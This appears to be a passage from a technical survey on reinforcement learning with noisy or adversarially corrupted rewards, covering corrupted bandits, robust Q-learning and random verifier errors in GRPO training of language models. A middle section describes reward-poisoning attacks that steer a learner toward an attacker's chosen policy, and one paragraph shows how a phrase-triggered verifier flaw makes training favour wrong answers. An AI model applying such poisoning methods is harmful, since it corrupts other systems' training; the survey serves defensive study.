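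Another result from El Mansouri and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much chance affects these scores. With standard GRPO and Qwen3-0.6B, they also tested the surrogate reward normalized by its own standard deviation, which should cancel the correction and match uncorrected training. It did with flipped rewards, scoring 75.44% against 75.73%, but with the Llama3.1-8B reward model it scored 72.82% against 76.47%. Since the two runs should be equivalent, this gap of 3.65 points more likely comes from variation between runs or a detail of the implementation, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as evidence that the method needs both of its parts. The full correction scored 79.12%, a smaller difference of 2.65 points over uncorrected training.

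### The conditions for an unbiased correction

The proofs assume that the learner knows the error rates and that these rates depend only on whether a response is right. In language-model training, using the wrong rates is less of a problem than having rates that depend on something else, because each response is a single action and the mistake mostly rescales the update. In tasks with many steps, an incorrect false-positive rate adds a small bonus or penalty to every step, so the policy may again learn to prolong or shorten episodes.

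The correction can also work, within limits, when error rates vary between prompts. The theory in *Noise-corrected GRPO* allows each prompt to have its own rates, but the experiments use a single pair for the whole dataset. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. A single correction factor would boost the easy problems too much and the hard ones too little, but each prompt's update would still favour right answers as long as that prompt's *J* is positive.

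Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on the response. The false-positive rate was 20%, and the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% with uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. However, *J* was positive for every format, so a right answer was always more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one.

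When errors depend on the response, the update contains an extra term, which the paper identifies as the covariance between the errors and the slopes of the log-probability. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer exactly when it contains a certain phrase, as 10% of wrong answers do. The overall false-positive rate is still 10%, so the learner applies the same correction as before. Right answers have an average surrogate reward of 1, but wrong answers with the phrase always get 1.29, so training favours them over right answers. A wrong answer key also makes errors depend on the response, because it rewards one particular wrong answer every time.

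## Learning when the total amount of corruption is bounded

The corrections for random errors require fixed error rates. Somebody who falsifies rewards on purpose can choose when to do it, so no confusion matrix describes the errors. Lykouris and colleagues instead use a corruption budget, *C*, which limits only the total change to the rewards. This differs from a limit on the number of corrupt states, because a corrupt state can give a wrong reward on every visit. The theorems then show how regret grows with *C* and the number of rounds, *T*.

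### Adversaries that act before or after the learner

A weak adversary decides how to change each action's reward before the learner draws an action, while a strong adversary decides after seeing which action the learner has drawn.

Randomness protects the learner against a weak adversary, but many standard algorithms don't randomize. UCB, for example, always draws the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, so anyone who knows the past rewards can predict its next draw. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an adversary can then corrupt the best arm exactly when such a learner is about to draw it.

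For a weak adversary, the largest change it makes to any arm in a round counts toward the total corruption, even if the learner draws another arm. For a strong adversary, only changes to rewards that the learner receives count.

### Why regret must grow with the budget

Suppose a bandit has two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The adversary makes both arms show 0.5, which uses 0.5 of its corruption budget per round, so a budget of 20 lasts 40 rounds.

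During these rounds the learner sees the same rewards whichever arm is the good one. Each draw adds 1 to the regret in one of the two cases and nothing in the other. The two regrets therefore add up to 40, so at least one of them is 20 or more, the adversary's whole budget. This holds even if the learner knows *C*, and however long the run is. The argument is the mirror-image proof from the no-free-lunch theorem, except that the adversary's total corruption is limited.

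With more arms, the timing of the adversary's move matters. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the adversary hides the good arm by reporting its reward as 0.

- A weak adversary pays 1 in every round, so a budget of 20 hides the arm for 20 rounds. This costs the learner at most 20.
- A strong adversary pays only when the learner draws the good arm, so it can hide the arm for 20 draws. In the first 200 rounds, the learner must draw at least one of the ten arms 20 times or fewer. If this is the good arm, the learner has seen nothing but zeros and has wasted at least 180 rounds.

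The strong adversary causes about *K* times as much loss with the same budget, where *K* is the number of arms. Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2021 that no learner, randomised or not, can avoid a loss of this order.

Lykouris and colleagues needed a different proof because they measure regret using the corrupted rewards, and the hidden rounds add no regret under that measure. They showed that if a learner's regret grows only logarithmically on clean data, its regret on some corrupted bandits must grow in proportion to the corruption.

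### An algorithm that never discards an arm

The gap of an arm, Δ, is the difference between its average reward and the best arm's. A learner needs roughly 1/Δ² draws of an inferior arm to tell the two apart, and each draw adds Δ to the regret, so each inferior arm adds about 1/Δ. Without corruption, the best algorithms have regret of about the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, times the logarithm of *T*.

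Lykouris and colleagues protected an elimination algorithm by running several copies at different speeds. The slow copies get few of the rounds, and therefore little of the corruption, and they can override the fast ones. The algorithm's regret bound is the clean regret multiplied by about *KC*. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a bound that adds about *KC* to the clean regret instead. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and *C* = 20, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the clean regret is 90, the 2018 bound is 10 × 20 × 90 = 18,000, and the 2019 bound is 10 × 20 + 90 = 290.

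Their algorithm is called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs and keeps an estimated gap for each arm, which starts at 1. In epoch *m* it does the following:

1. It plans λ/gap² draws for each arm, where λ is a constant. The length of the epoch is the sum of these numbers.
2. In each round it draws an arm at random, with a probability proportional to the arm's planned draws.
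3. At the end of the epoch, it divides each arm's total reward by its planned draws to get an average.
4. It subtracts a sixteenth of each arm's old gap from that arm's average and takes the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best reward.
5. The new gap of an arm is this estimate minus the arm's average, but never less than 1/2^*m*.

Suppose arm A pays 0.9 on average and arm B pays 0.8, and λ is 100. A weak adversary makes A look worthless throughout the first epoch, which costs it 0.9 × 200 = 180, and then stops. If we ignore chance variation, the algorithm runs like this:

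| Epoch | Planned draws of A | Planned draws of B | Observed average of A | Observed average of B | New gap of A | New gap of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.738 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 184 | 400 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 25,600 | 11,767 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.096 |
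| 6 | 102,400 | 10,829 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.098 |

An elimination algorithm could have dropped A permanently after the first epoch. BARBAR instead draws A less often in the second epoch, and by the third the attack no longer has any effect, because each estimate uses only the previous epoch's data. From then on, the planned draws of A quadruple with each epoch, while those of B settle near 100/0.1² = 10,000.

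Drawing arms at random limits how far the adversary can shift an arm's average reward. Let *N* be the length of an epoch, *n* the planned number of draws of an arm, and *c* the corruption during that epoch. On average, the arm's draws receive a fraction *n*/*N* of the corruption, or *cn*/*N* in total. Spread over *n* draws, this shifts the arm's average reward by *c*/*N*, however rarely the learner draws the arm.

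An error of that size leads the learner to overuse arms that are worse than the best arm by a similar amount. The next epoch is at most 4*K* times as long, so the error adds about 4*K* × *c* to the regret. The error also affects later epochs, but its influence shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch while the epochs typically grow by a factor of four, so the added regret halves each time. Over all epochs, the corruption adds regret on the order of *KC*.

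Gupta and colleagues give an example in which their algorithm loses this much, and they left open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor *K* in general. Their constants are also large. For ten arms, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, λ is about 10,600 in their proof, so the first epoch would take more than 100,000 rounds.

### Tasks with many steps

In an episodic task, the learner chooses a policy, follows it for a fixed number of steps and starts again. *C* is now the total corruption over all episodes. The adversary may also change the transitions, so that an action leads to a state it normally wouldn't.

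Lykouris and other co-authors extended the layered method to this setting. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) instead treats every policy as an arm and applies BARBAR's sampling rule. With ten states, four actions and five steps, there are 4^50 deterministic policies, or about 10^30, so the learner can't try them one by one. It estimates the values of many policies from the same episodes, which keeps the amount of data manageable, but the computation remains too large.

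Chen, Du and Jamieson measure reward corruption and transition corruption separately. Against a weak adversary, the corruption term in their bound grows linearly with *C* if the adversary changes only rewards, and quadratically if it also changes transitions. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduces the quadratic dependence to a linear one against a weak adversary.

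The table compares the three bounds for a million episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the environment. Regret cannot exceed 1,000,000, so a larger bound guarantees nothing.

| Result | Bound | *C* = 10 | *C* = 100 | *C* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and co-authors, episodic tasks | (1 + *C*)√*T* + *C*² | 11,100 | 111,000 | no guarantee |
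| Chen, Du and Jamieson | √*T* + *C*² | 1,100 | 11,000 | no guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues | √*T* + *C* | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

### Guessing an unknown budget

A learner that knows *C* can widen its margins of error to allow for the corruption, but designers rarely know *C*. If they guess too low, the learner may rely on corrupted data, and if they guess too high, it explores for longer than necessary. Wei and colleagues' method runs several learners at once, each with its own guess, and detects which guesses are too low.

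With a million episodes, the smallest guess is about 1,000, since guarding against less corruption than √*T* would not improve the bound. Rounding to powers of two gives guesses of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on. In each episode the algorithm picks one learner at random, choosing the one with the lowest guess about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, the next an eighth, and so on.

A learner that runs in a quarter of the episodes encounters about a quarter of the corruption, so if the total is 2,048, it has to withstand about 512. The learner that guesses a total of 4,096 runs in an eighth of the episodes, so it also has to withstand about 512. All of the learners therefore need similar margins, however high their guesses.

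The algorithm then divides each learner's total reward by its share of the episodes, so that the totals can be compared. If a learner with a low guess does worse than one with a higher guess by more than chance and the learners' normal regret would explain, the low guess must be wrong. The algorithm drops the lowest guess and restarts with the remaining ones. Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it never restarts while the corruption is below the lowest guess. Because the guesses double, a few restarts are enough, and not knowing *C* worsens the regret bound only by logarithmic factors.

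This relies on a weak adversary. A strong one could see which learner was running and concentrate its budget there.

### What the unknown budget costs against a strong adversary

A learner that does not know *C* can have very large regret against a strong adversary. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, arm B always gives 0, and a learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000 when there is no corruption. Each draw of B adds 0.5 to the regret, so this learner draws B at most 2,000 times.

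Now suppose that B's true reward is 1, and a strong adversary changes it to 0 whenever the learner draws B. The learner observes the same rewards as before, so it behaves in the same way. The total corruption is at most 2,000, and the learner's regret is at least 0.5 × 998,000 = 499,000.

A learner that knew the budget was 2,000 would draw B more than 2,000 times and discover its true value. If B turned out to be worthless, the learner would have lost about 1,000 in reward. A learner that doesn't know *C* must choose in advance between doing well on clean data and resisting large budgets. A weak adversary could not run the same attack with a small budget on a learner that draws at random, because it would have to falsify B's reward in nearly every round.

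A *C*² term in a regret bound can therefore reflect a real limit. Chen, Du and Jamieson prove a regret bound of about √*T* + *C*² against a strong adversary, for a learner that doesn't know *C*. The bound becomes trivial when *C* reaches about √*T*, and the two-armed example shows that any learner whose regret is about √*T* without corruption fails at about that point.

The problem arises because the learner gets feedback on the neglected arm only by drawing it. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (Zuo, 2023) studies a task without this problem. For example, a clinic guesses the best dose for each patient and learns only whether the guess was too high or too low. The best dose changes gradually with one characteristic of the patient, and a strong adversary flips *C* of the answers. Even if the learner doesn't know *C*, its total error is at most proportional to *C* log *T*.

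Zuo's algorithm keeps a range of plausible doses for each group of similar patients. Whenever it splits a group in two, it tests both ends of the range for each new group. If the answers contradict the range, it starts again for that group. The tested doses are close to the learner's current estimates, so the tests add little loss, and the adversary must use some of its corruption budget to falsify the results. Zuo also notes that the loss must grow with *C*, since an adversary that flips answers at random in the first *C* rounds gives the learner no information in those rounds.

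### Rarely sampled actions and linear rewards

When there are too many actions to try each one, a learner needs structure that lets it generalise. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of *d* numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with *d* unknown weights. For example, an advertisement might be represented by features such as size, colour and topic, so each click gives the learner information about other advertisements that share those features.

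For a fixed set of weights, a known *C* and a strong adversary, the growth rate of regret is settled. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) gives it as *d*√*T* + *dC*, up to logarithms. With *d* = 10, *T* = 1,000,000 rounds and *C* = 100, the first term is 10,000 and the second, which comes from corruption, is 1,000.

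The first algorithm to reach this rate, by He and colleagues in 2022, gives less weight to observations of actions the learner is still uncertain about, because a false reward does the most harm when there are few others to compare it with. In the simplest case, where each action's reward is estimated separately, the uncertainty about an action after *n* observations is about 1/√*n*, and the next observation gets a weight of α√*n*, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.1, an observation counts about half after 25 earlier ones and fully after 100. The learner doesn't need to identify the false rewards, only to know *C* so that it can choose α small enough to keep their total effect constant.

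*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) extends this weighting to learners that build a model of the environment's transitions and plan with it. The regret bound also has the form √*T* + *C*. In linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in *d* features, its corruption term matches the paper's lower bound of *HdC* up to logarithms, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. The method is similar to that used for corrupted rewards, but the result does not directly cover them, because the adversary changes the transitions and the learner knows the reward function.

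#### How rare actions multiply the damage

Learning is harder when the weights change from round to round in ways the learner can't predict. Learners for this setting have to use the one reward they see to estimate what every action would have earned. To do so, they divide that reward by the probability of the action they took, which magnifies any corruption in the rewards of rarely chosen actions.

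Suppose a learner draws an action with probability 0.01, or about 100 times in 10,000 rounds. A strong adversary can add 1 to the action's reward each time the learner draws it, for a total corruption of about 100. Each change adds 1/0.01 = 100 to the action's estimated total reward, so the estimate rises by about 10,000, or 1 per round. A weak adversary with the same budget can add 1 to the reward in only 100 rounds, and the learner draws the action in about one of them. The estimated total then rises by about 100, or 0.01 per round. The weak adversary would need a budget of 10,000 to match the strong one.

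Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this amplification, but their regret bound was √(*d*³*T*) + *dC*, and they left open whether the first term could be as small as *d*√*T*. In October 2026, Qiwei Di and Quanquan Gu showed that it can in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. With *d* = 10 and a million rounds, this lowers the first term from about 31,600 to 10,000. The corruption term remains *dC*, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

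Instead of dividing by the action's probability, Di and Gu's algorithm assigns each action a number called a radius, which can only grow during the run and limits how far one false reward can move the estimates. It also adds a bonus when choosing probabilities to offset the remaining error. The algorithm needs to know *C*. It is explicit for a finite list of actions, but for a continuous range the proof replaces the range with a list whose length grows exponentially with *d*, so that case still lacks an efficient algorithm.

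### A fixed fraction of corrupted rewards

All of these bounds are useful only if *C* grows more slowly than *T*. If an adversary corrupts 1% of the rewards, *C* is 0.01*T*. A regret of √*T* + *C* is then about 11,000 after a million rounds and 1,010,000 after 100 million, so the guaranteed average regret per round levels off at 0.01 instead of approaching zero.

The usual statistical model of this situation is Huber contamination, named after Peter Huber for his work in the 1960s. Each reward is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from a distribution that the adversary chooses freely. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* applies this model to Q-learning and measures the largest error in the estimated long-run value of any action in any state, rather than regret.

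The paper proves that for any estimation method there is an MDP in which this error is, with probability at least 1/4, no smaller than a constant times

σ√ε / (1 − γ)

where σ² is the largest variance that the true rewards may have and γ is the discount factor. More data do not reduce it. Two cases that look the same to the learner show where the square root comes from. Let ε be 0.01 and σ be 1.

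- In one case, the true reward is always 0. The adversary replaces 1% of the rewards with 10.
- In the other case, the true reward is 10 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance just under 1. The adversary's rewards follow the same distribution, so they change nothing.

The learner observes a reward of 10 in 1% of rounds in both cases, but the true average is 0 in one case and 0.1 in the other. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. If the learner can repeat the action forever, its long-run value with a discount factor of 0.9 is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

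The example needs true rewards that are occasionally very large, which the theorem allows because it assumes only that their variance is finite. A learner then can't tell one of these rare true rewards from a corrupted one. The limit disappears when true rewards have no randomness, since σ is then 0.

When rewards lie within a known range, a learner can estimate an average with an error proportional to ε by clipping every observation to that range, as Maity and Mitra (2026) prove in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*. For ε = 0.01 and a range of 1, the error is on the order of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for unbounded rewards with σ = 1.

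When the range is unknown, both papers use a trimmed mean. The learner uses half of its observations of a state and action to find cut-offs near the highest and lowest values. It then moves any values in the other half that fall outside the cut-offs to the nearest cut-off and averages that half. The 2025 algorithm does this after every step. Its error bound contains √ε divided by the share of steps that the learner spends on the least-visited state and action. If that share is 1%, the division makes the corruption term 100 times larger. The lower bound has no such factor.

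Maity and Mitra, who also wrote the 2025 paper, closed this gap by collecting data in large batches and updating the estimates only once per batch. A batch gives even rare states enough observations for a reliable trimmed mean, and the number of batches needs to grow only logarithmically with *T*. When the rewards are corrupted but the states are correct, the corruption term matches the lower bound up to a constant. The learner still has to know ε or an upper bound on it, and the trimming step assumes that ε is below about 8%.

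### When an attacker can choose the policy

The adversaries so far only want the learner to lose reward, whereas a reward-poisoning attacker wants it to adopt a particular policy. The two-armed example with B's hidden reward shows the method. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy, which makes that policy look best. A learner whose average regret tends to zero then deviates from it less and less often, so the average corruption per round also tends to zero.

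But this does not work in every environment. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient in linear MDPs. The attacker needs an alternative reward function that

- is linear in the same features as the true one,
- equals the true reward wherever the target policy goes, and
- makes the target policy's action strictly the best in every state which that policy visits.

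A standard optimisation program can check whether such a function exists. If it does, the attack succeeds against any learner whose average regret tends to zero, with total corruption that grows more slowly than time. If it doesn't, the attack needs total corruption that grows in proportion to time, even against a standard algorithm with no defences. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such cases intrinsically robust.

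A bandit with a single feature shows how structure can protect the learner. Suppose the feature is 1 for action A and 0.5 for action B, and the reward is the feature times an unknown weight, which is 1. An attacker who wants the learner to choose B must leave B's reward at 0.5. A learner that mostly chooses B will then infer that the weight is 1, and therefore that A's reward is 1. If A and B had separate weights, as in an ordinary bandit, the attacker could lower A's reward without contradicting what the learner had seen of B.

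Robustness in this sense is specific to one target policy, so an environment that resists one target may be vulnerable to another. An attacker who only wants to do harm has more freedom than one who wants a particular result. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested the condition on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks by learning an approximate linear description of each environment. Environments classed as robust under the condition were much harder to poison than the others, but the researchers caution that the guarantee applies to the linear description and might not hold for the original environment.

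## Random verifier errors in language-model training

The gradient corrections require estimates of a verifier's error rates. Rad and colleagues study whether random errors, when developers train without these corrections, affect only how fast a language model learns or also the performance it eventually reaches. They use a simplified model of GRPO that tracks only the probability of a wrong response to each prompt.

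### A model with two kinds of response

The model is a mean-field one, which means that it replaces each random update with its average. It assumes small steps and sorts all responses to a prompt into right and wrong. Let *p* be the probability of a wrong response, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) as in the boat example, let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. The derivation then goes as follows:

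1. The average observed reward is 1 − *b* for a right response and *a* for a wrong one. Over all responses it is *q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) + *pa*.
2. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)).
3. GRPO subtracts *q* from every reward and divides by σ. The average advantage of a right response is therefore higher than that of a wrong one by (1 − *b* − *a*)/σ, which is *J*/σ.
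4. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − *p* for a wrong response and −*p* for a right one. Weighting each kind by its probability gives an average change in *z* of −η*p*(1 − *p*)*J*/σ, where η is the learning rate.
5. A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much.

The average change in the share of wrong responses per update is therefore

−η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

If a verifier has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, and the model answers a prompt wrongly half of the time, then the verifier accepts a fraction *q* = 0.45 of responses. The standard deviation of the reward is σ = 0.497, and the advantage gap between correct and wrong responses is 0.7/0.497 = 1.41. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update lowers the share of wrong responses from 50% to about 48.2%. With a perfect verifier, the gap would be 2 and the share would fall to 47.5%.

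Learning is fastest on prompts of medium difficulty. With a perfect verifier, an update at *p* = 0.5 is about 4.6 times as large as one at 0.1 and about 127 times as large as one at 0.01.

### The phase transition at *J* = 0

Everything in the formula except *J* is positive when *p* is between 0 and 1, so the sign of *J* alone determines the direction of learning.

- If *J* is above zero, the share of wrong responses falls towards 0.
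- If *J* is zero, right and wrong responses have the same average advantage, and the share changes only by chance.
- If *J* is below zero, the share of wrong responses rises towards 1, however good the model was at the start.

Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition because a small change in the verifier around *J* = 0 reverses the final result. A model would eventually learn to answer correctly if the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 45%, but incorrectly if both were 55%.

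They also conclude that, for any positive *J*, the share of wrong responses goes to zero even with a poor verifier, though later than with a perfect one.

### How much slower noisy learning is

The equation simplifies when few wrong responses remain. If the verifier makes no false negatives, the rewards in a group become nearly identical as the model improves, so σ shrinks, and GRPO's division by σ keeps the updates large. The share of wrong responses after *t* updates is then about 4/(η²*Jt*²). If the verifier does make false negatives, some right responses go unrewarded however good the model is, so σ levels off at √(*b*(1 − *b*)) and the share falls only as σ/(η*Jt*).

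For an error share of 1%, the formulas work out like this:

- With no noise, *t* = 2/(η√0.01) = 20/η.
- With both error rates at 10%, σ is 0.3 and *J* is 0.8, so *t* = 0.3/(0.8 × 0.01η) = 37.5/η.
- With both at 30%, σ is 0.458 and *J* is 0.4, so *t* = 0.458/(0.4 × 0.01η), or about 115/η.

At a learning rate of 0.2, these are 100, 188 and 573 updates. The formulas leave out the early part of training. Solving the full equation from a start at 50% wrong gives somewhat longer times for the noisy cases:

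| False-positive and false-negative rates | *J* | Time to 1% wrong, late-time formula | Time to 1% wrong, full equation | Wrong responses left after 20/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 1.0 | 20/η | 20/η | 1% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.8 | 37.5/η | 46/η | 3% |
| 30% and 30% | 0.4 | 115/η | 126/η | 8% |

The gap widens as the target gets stricter. For a target of 0.1% wrong answers, the late-time formulas give 63/η without noise and 375/η with 10% errors of each kind.

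The paper sums up the slowdown in a time-rescaling equation, in which the speed of noisy learning divided by the speed of noise-free learning is proportional to 1/*J*. As printed, this can't be right, since a worse verifier would then make learning faster. The accompanying text puts it the other way round, saying that at *J* = 0.5 training needs about twice as many steps. Dividing the noisy equation by the noise-free one gives the ratio of the speeds:

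*J* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / σ

El Mansouri and colleagues found that GRPO's update shrinks by this same factor. The printed fraction therefore roughly fits the time needed, not the speed. If both error rates are 25% (*J* = 0.5), noisy learning is exactly half as fast when half of the responses are wrong. When 1% are wrong, it is nearly nine times slower, because σ stays large.

### Limits of the model

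The equation contains the factor (1 − *p*)², so a model that always gets a prompt wrong will continue to do so. This kind of reinforcement learning can make a correct solution more common only if the model already samples it. Prompts with very rare correct solutions are almost as unlikely to improve in practice. If one response in 1,000 is right, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a right response, but a verifier with a 10% false-positive rate rewards at least one wrong response in about 57% of groups.

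The mean-field equation does not capture this problem because it averages over sampling. Rad and colleagues compare the effect of finite groups to genetic drift, in which chance changes the frequency of a gene. The random part of each update is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so it is half as large for groups of 32 as for groups of eight.

A fuller version of the model allows several right and several wrong ways of answering a prompt. If *J* is positive, the right way that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other right ones, while the remaining wrong responses spread out evenly over the wrong ways. Noise slows this process but doesn't prevent it. The paper calls the process a collapse of diversity, and it also happens with a perfect verifier.

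A further limit concerns the claim about the end point. The penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, pulls *p* back towards its starting value *p*₀, and learning stops where the two forces balance:

β × (log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))) = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is a tenth of η and half of the responses are wrong at the start, the model settles at 7% wrong responses with a perfect verifier, 11% with verifier error rates of 10%, and 21% with error rates of 30%. Longer training does not lower these percentages, because they are equilibria.

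The penalty also softens the phase transition. With both error rates at 70%, *J* is −0.4 and the model ends up wrong 79% of the time instead of 100%. El Mansouri and colleagues found the same lower end point with a different version of the update, and they also prove that the model still ends up better than it started when *J* is positive.

### Code-generation runs at six noise settings

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers flipped the results at random, independently for each response. The table shows how many of 594 held-out problems the model solved at the first attempt after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

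| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change agrees with the sign of *J* in every row, but the drop in the last row is much larger than the equation predicts. If 87% of responses to every prompt were wrong at the start, the equation would make accuracy in the run with *J* = −0.1 change less than a third as fast as in the run with 70% false positives, which gained 1.8 points. The expected loss is therefore about half a point, but the model collapsed almost completely. A partial explanation suggested in the paper is that a failing model may write longer responses that exceed the length limit. The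 training software gives these a reward of zero whether or not they were heading towards a right answer, which adds false negatives and lowers *J* further. The run therefore shows that a bad verifier can ruin a model, but it is weak evidence for a sharp boundary at *J* = 0.

The two runs at *J* = 0.3 show that the kind of error also matters. False positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper presents this as support for its late-time rates, but those rates predict the opposite, since only the run without false negatives gets the faster 1/*t*² decline. By the late-time formulas, that run would reach 1% wrong after about 37/η, compared with 153/η for the run with 70% false negatives.

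The full equation resolves the conflict. At an error rate of 87%, a verifier that makes only false negatives rewards about 4% of responses, while one that makes only false positives rewards about 74%. Rewards vary less with false negatives (σ is 0.19, compared with 0.44), so dividing by σ makes the updates about 2.3 times larger. In groups of eight, the false-negative verifier's lead shrinks to about 25%, because 73% of the groups have no rewarded response and produce no update. Learning is equally fast with either verifier at an error rate of 50%, and faster with false positives below that. The experiment was far from the late stage that the formulas describe.

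The curves for positive *J* were still rising when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would have ended.

### Errors that hit a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied a different way of flipping rewards. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, sampling 16 programs per problem and rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they randomly decided for each group of 16 programs whether to invert all of its test results, and made a new decision each time the problem came up again. They also trained without a KL penalty.

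The table shows the highest average reward on 90 validation problems, scored by the real tests. The untrained model scored 0.487. The intervals cover variation between the three to six training runs per setting.

| Groups inverted | *J* | Peak reward | Difference from no noise, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
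| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

Peak scores overstate a run's performance because they are taken at its best point. The average of two fixed evaluations late in training gives similar results, falling by less than 1 point with up to 20% noise and by 2.0 points at 30%. But at 20%, the interval for the change in that average runs from −2.9 to +1.8, so the data are consistent with a loss of almost 3 points.

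In theory, the model should learn nothing at a 50% error rate, yet it improved from 0.487 to 0.599. This is at least partly because the researchers never inverted the −0.25 penalty for responses without a properly marked code block, so the model could still learn the format.

Whole-group errors do little harm because of how GRPO normalises rewards. If every reward *r* in a group becomes 1 − *r*, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. With 10% of groups inverted, the average advantage is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one. Learning slows down by a factor of exactly 1/*J*, the slowdown that Rad and colleagues claim for noise in general. In the two-response model, reaching 1% wrong answers would take 25/η with 10% of groups inverted and about 50/η with 30%, much less than the 46/η and 126/η for errors that affect each response separately.

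Errors in single responses also create reward differences between equally correct responses. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. Inverting the whole group gives every program a 0, so all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If the verifier wrongly rejects only one program, that program gets an advantage of −3.75 and the others get +0.25. With 10% of verdicts flipped independently, 81% of such groups contain at least one error. As the model improves, this noise makes up a larger share of its updates.

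Plesner and colleagues compared several noise patterns at a noise rate of 10%. Each score is the highest reached by a common stopping point, and most scores with noise come from one or two runs.

| What the researchers inverted | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results of a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results of a single response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
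| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

In both models, errors shared by the group harm training less than errors that affect responses separately. The average reward is the same in all four noisy patterns, so *J* cannot explain the difference.

Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, making one random decision per group for each kind of error. If only one of the two errors occurs, all rewards in the group become equal and the update vanishes. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the format penalty. As Plesner and colleagues acknowledge, this means the experiment can't show which kind of error is worse.

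They also found little loss outside programming. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with correct rewards and to 0.603 with rewards inverted in 30% of groups. Each setting had one run, using a variant of GRPO.

#### Flipped questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO, the method GRPO is derived from, and flipped the rewards for every answer to some of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% flipped, the model did not learn, as expected when *J* = 0.

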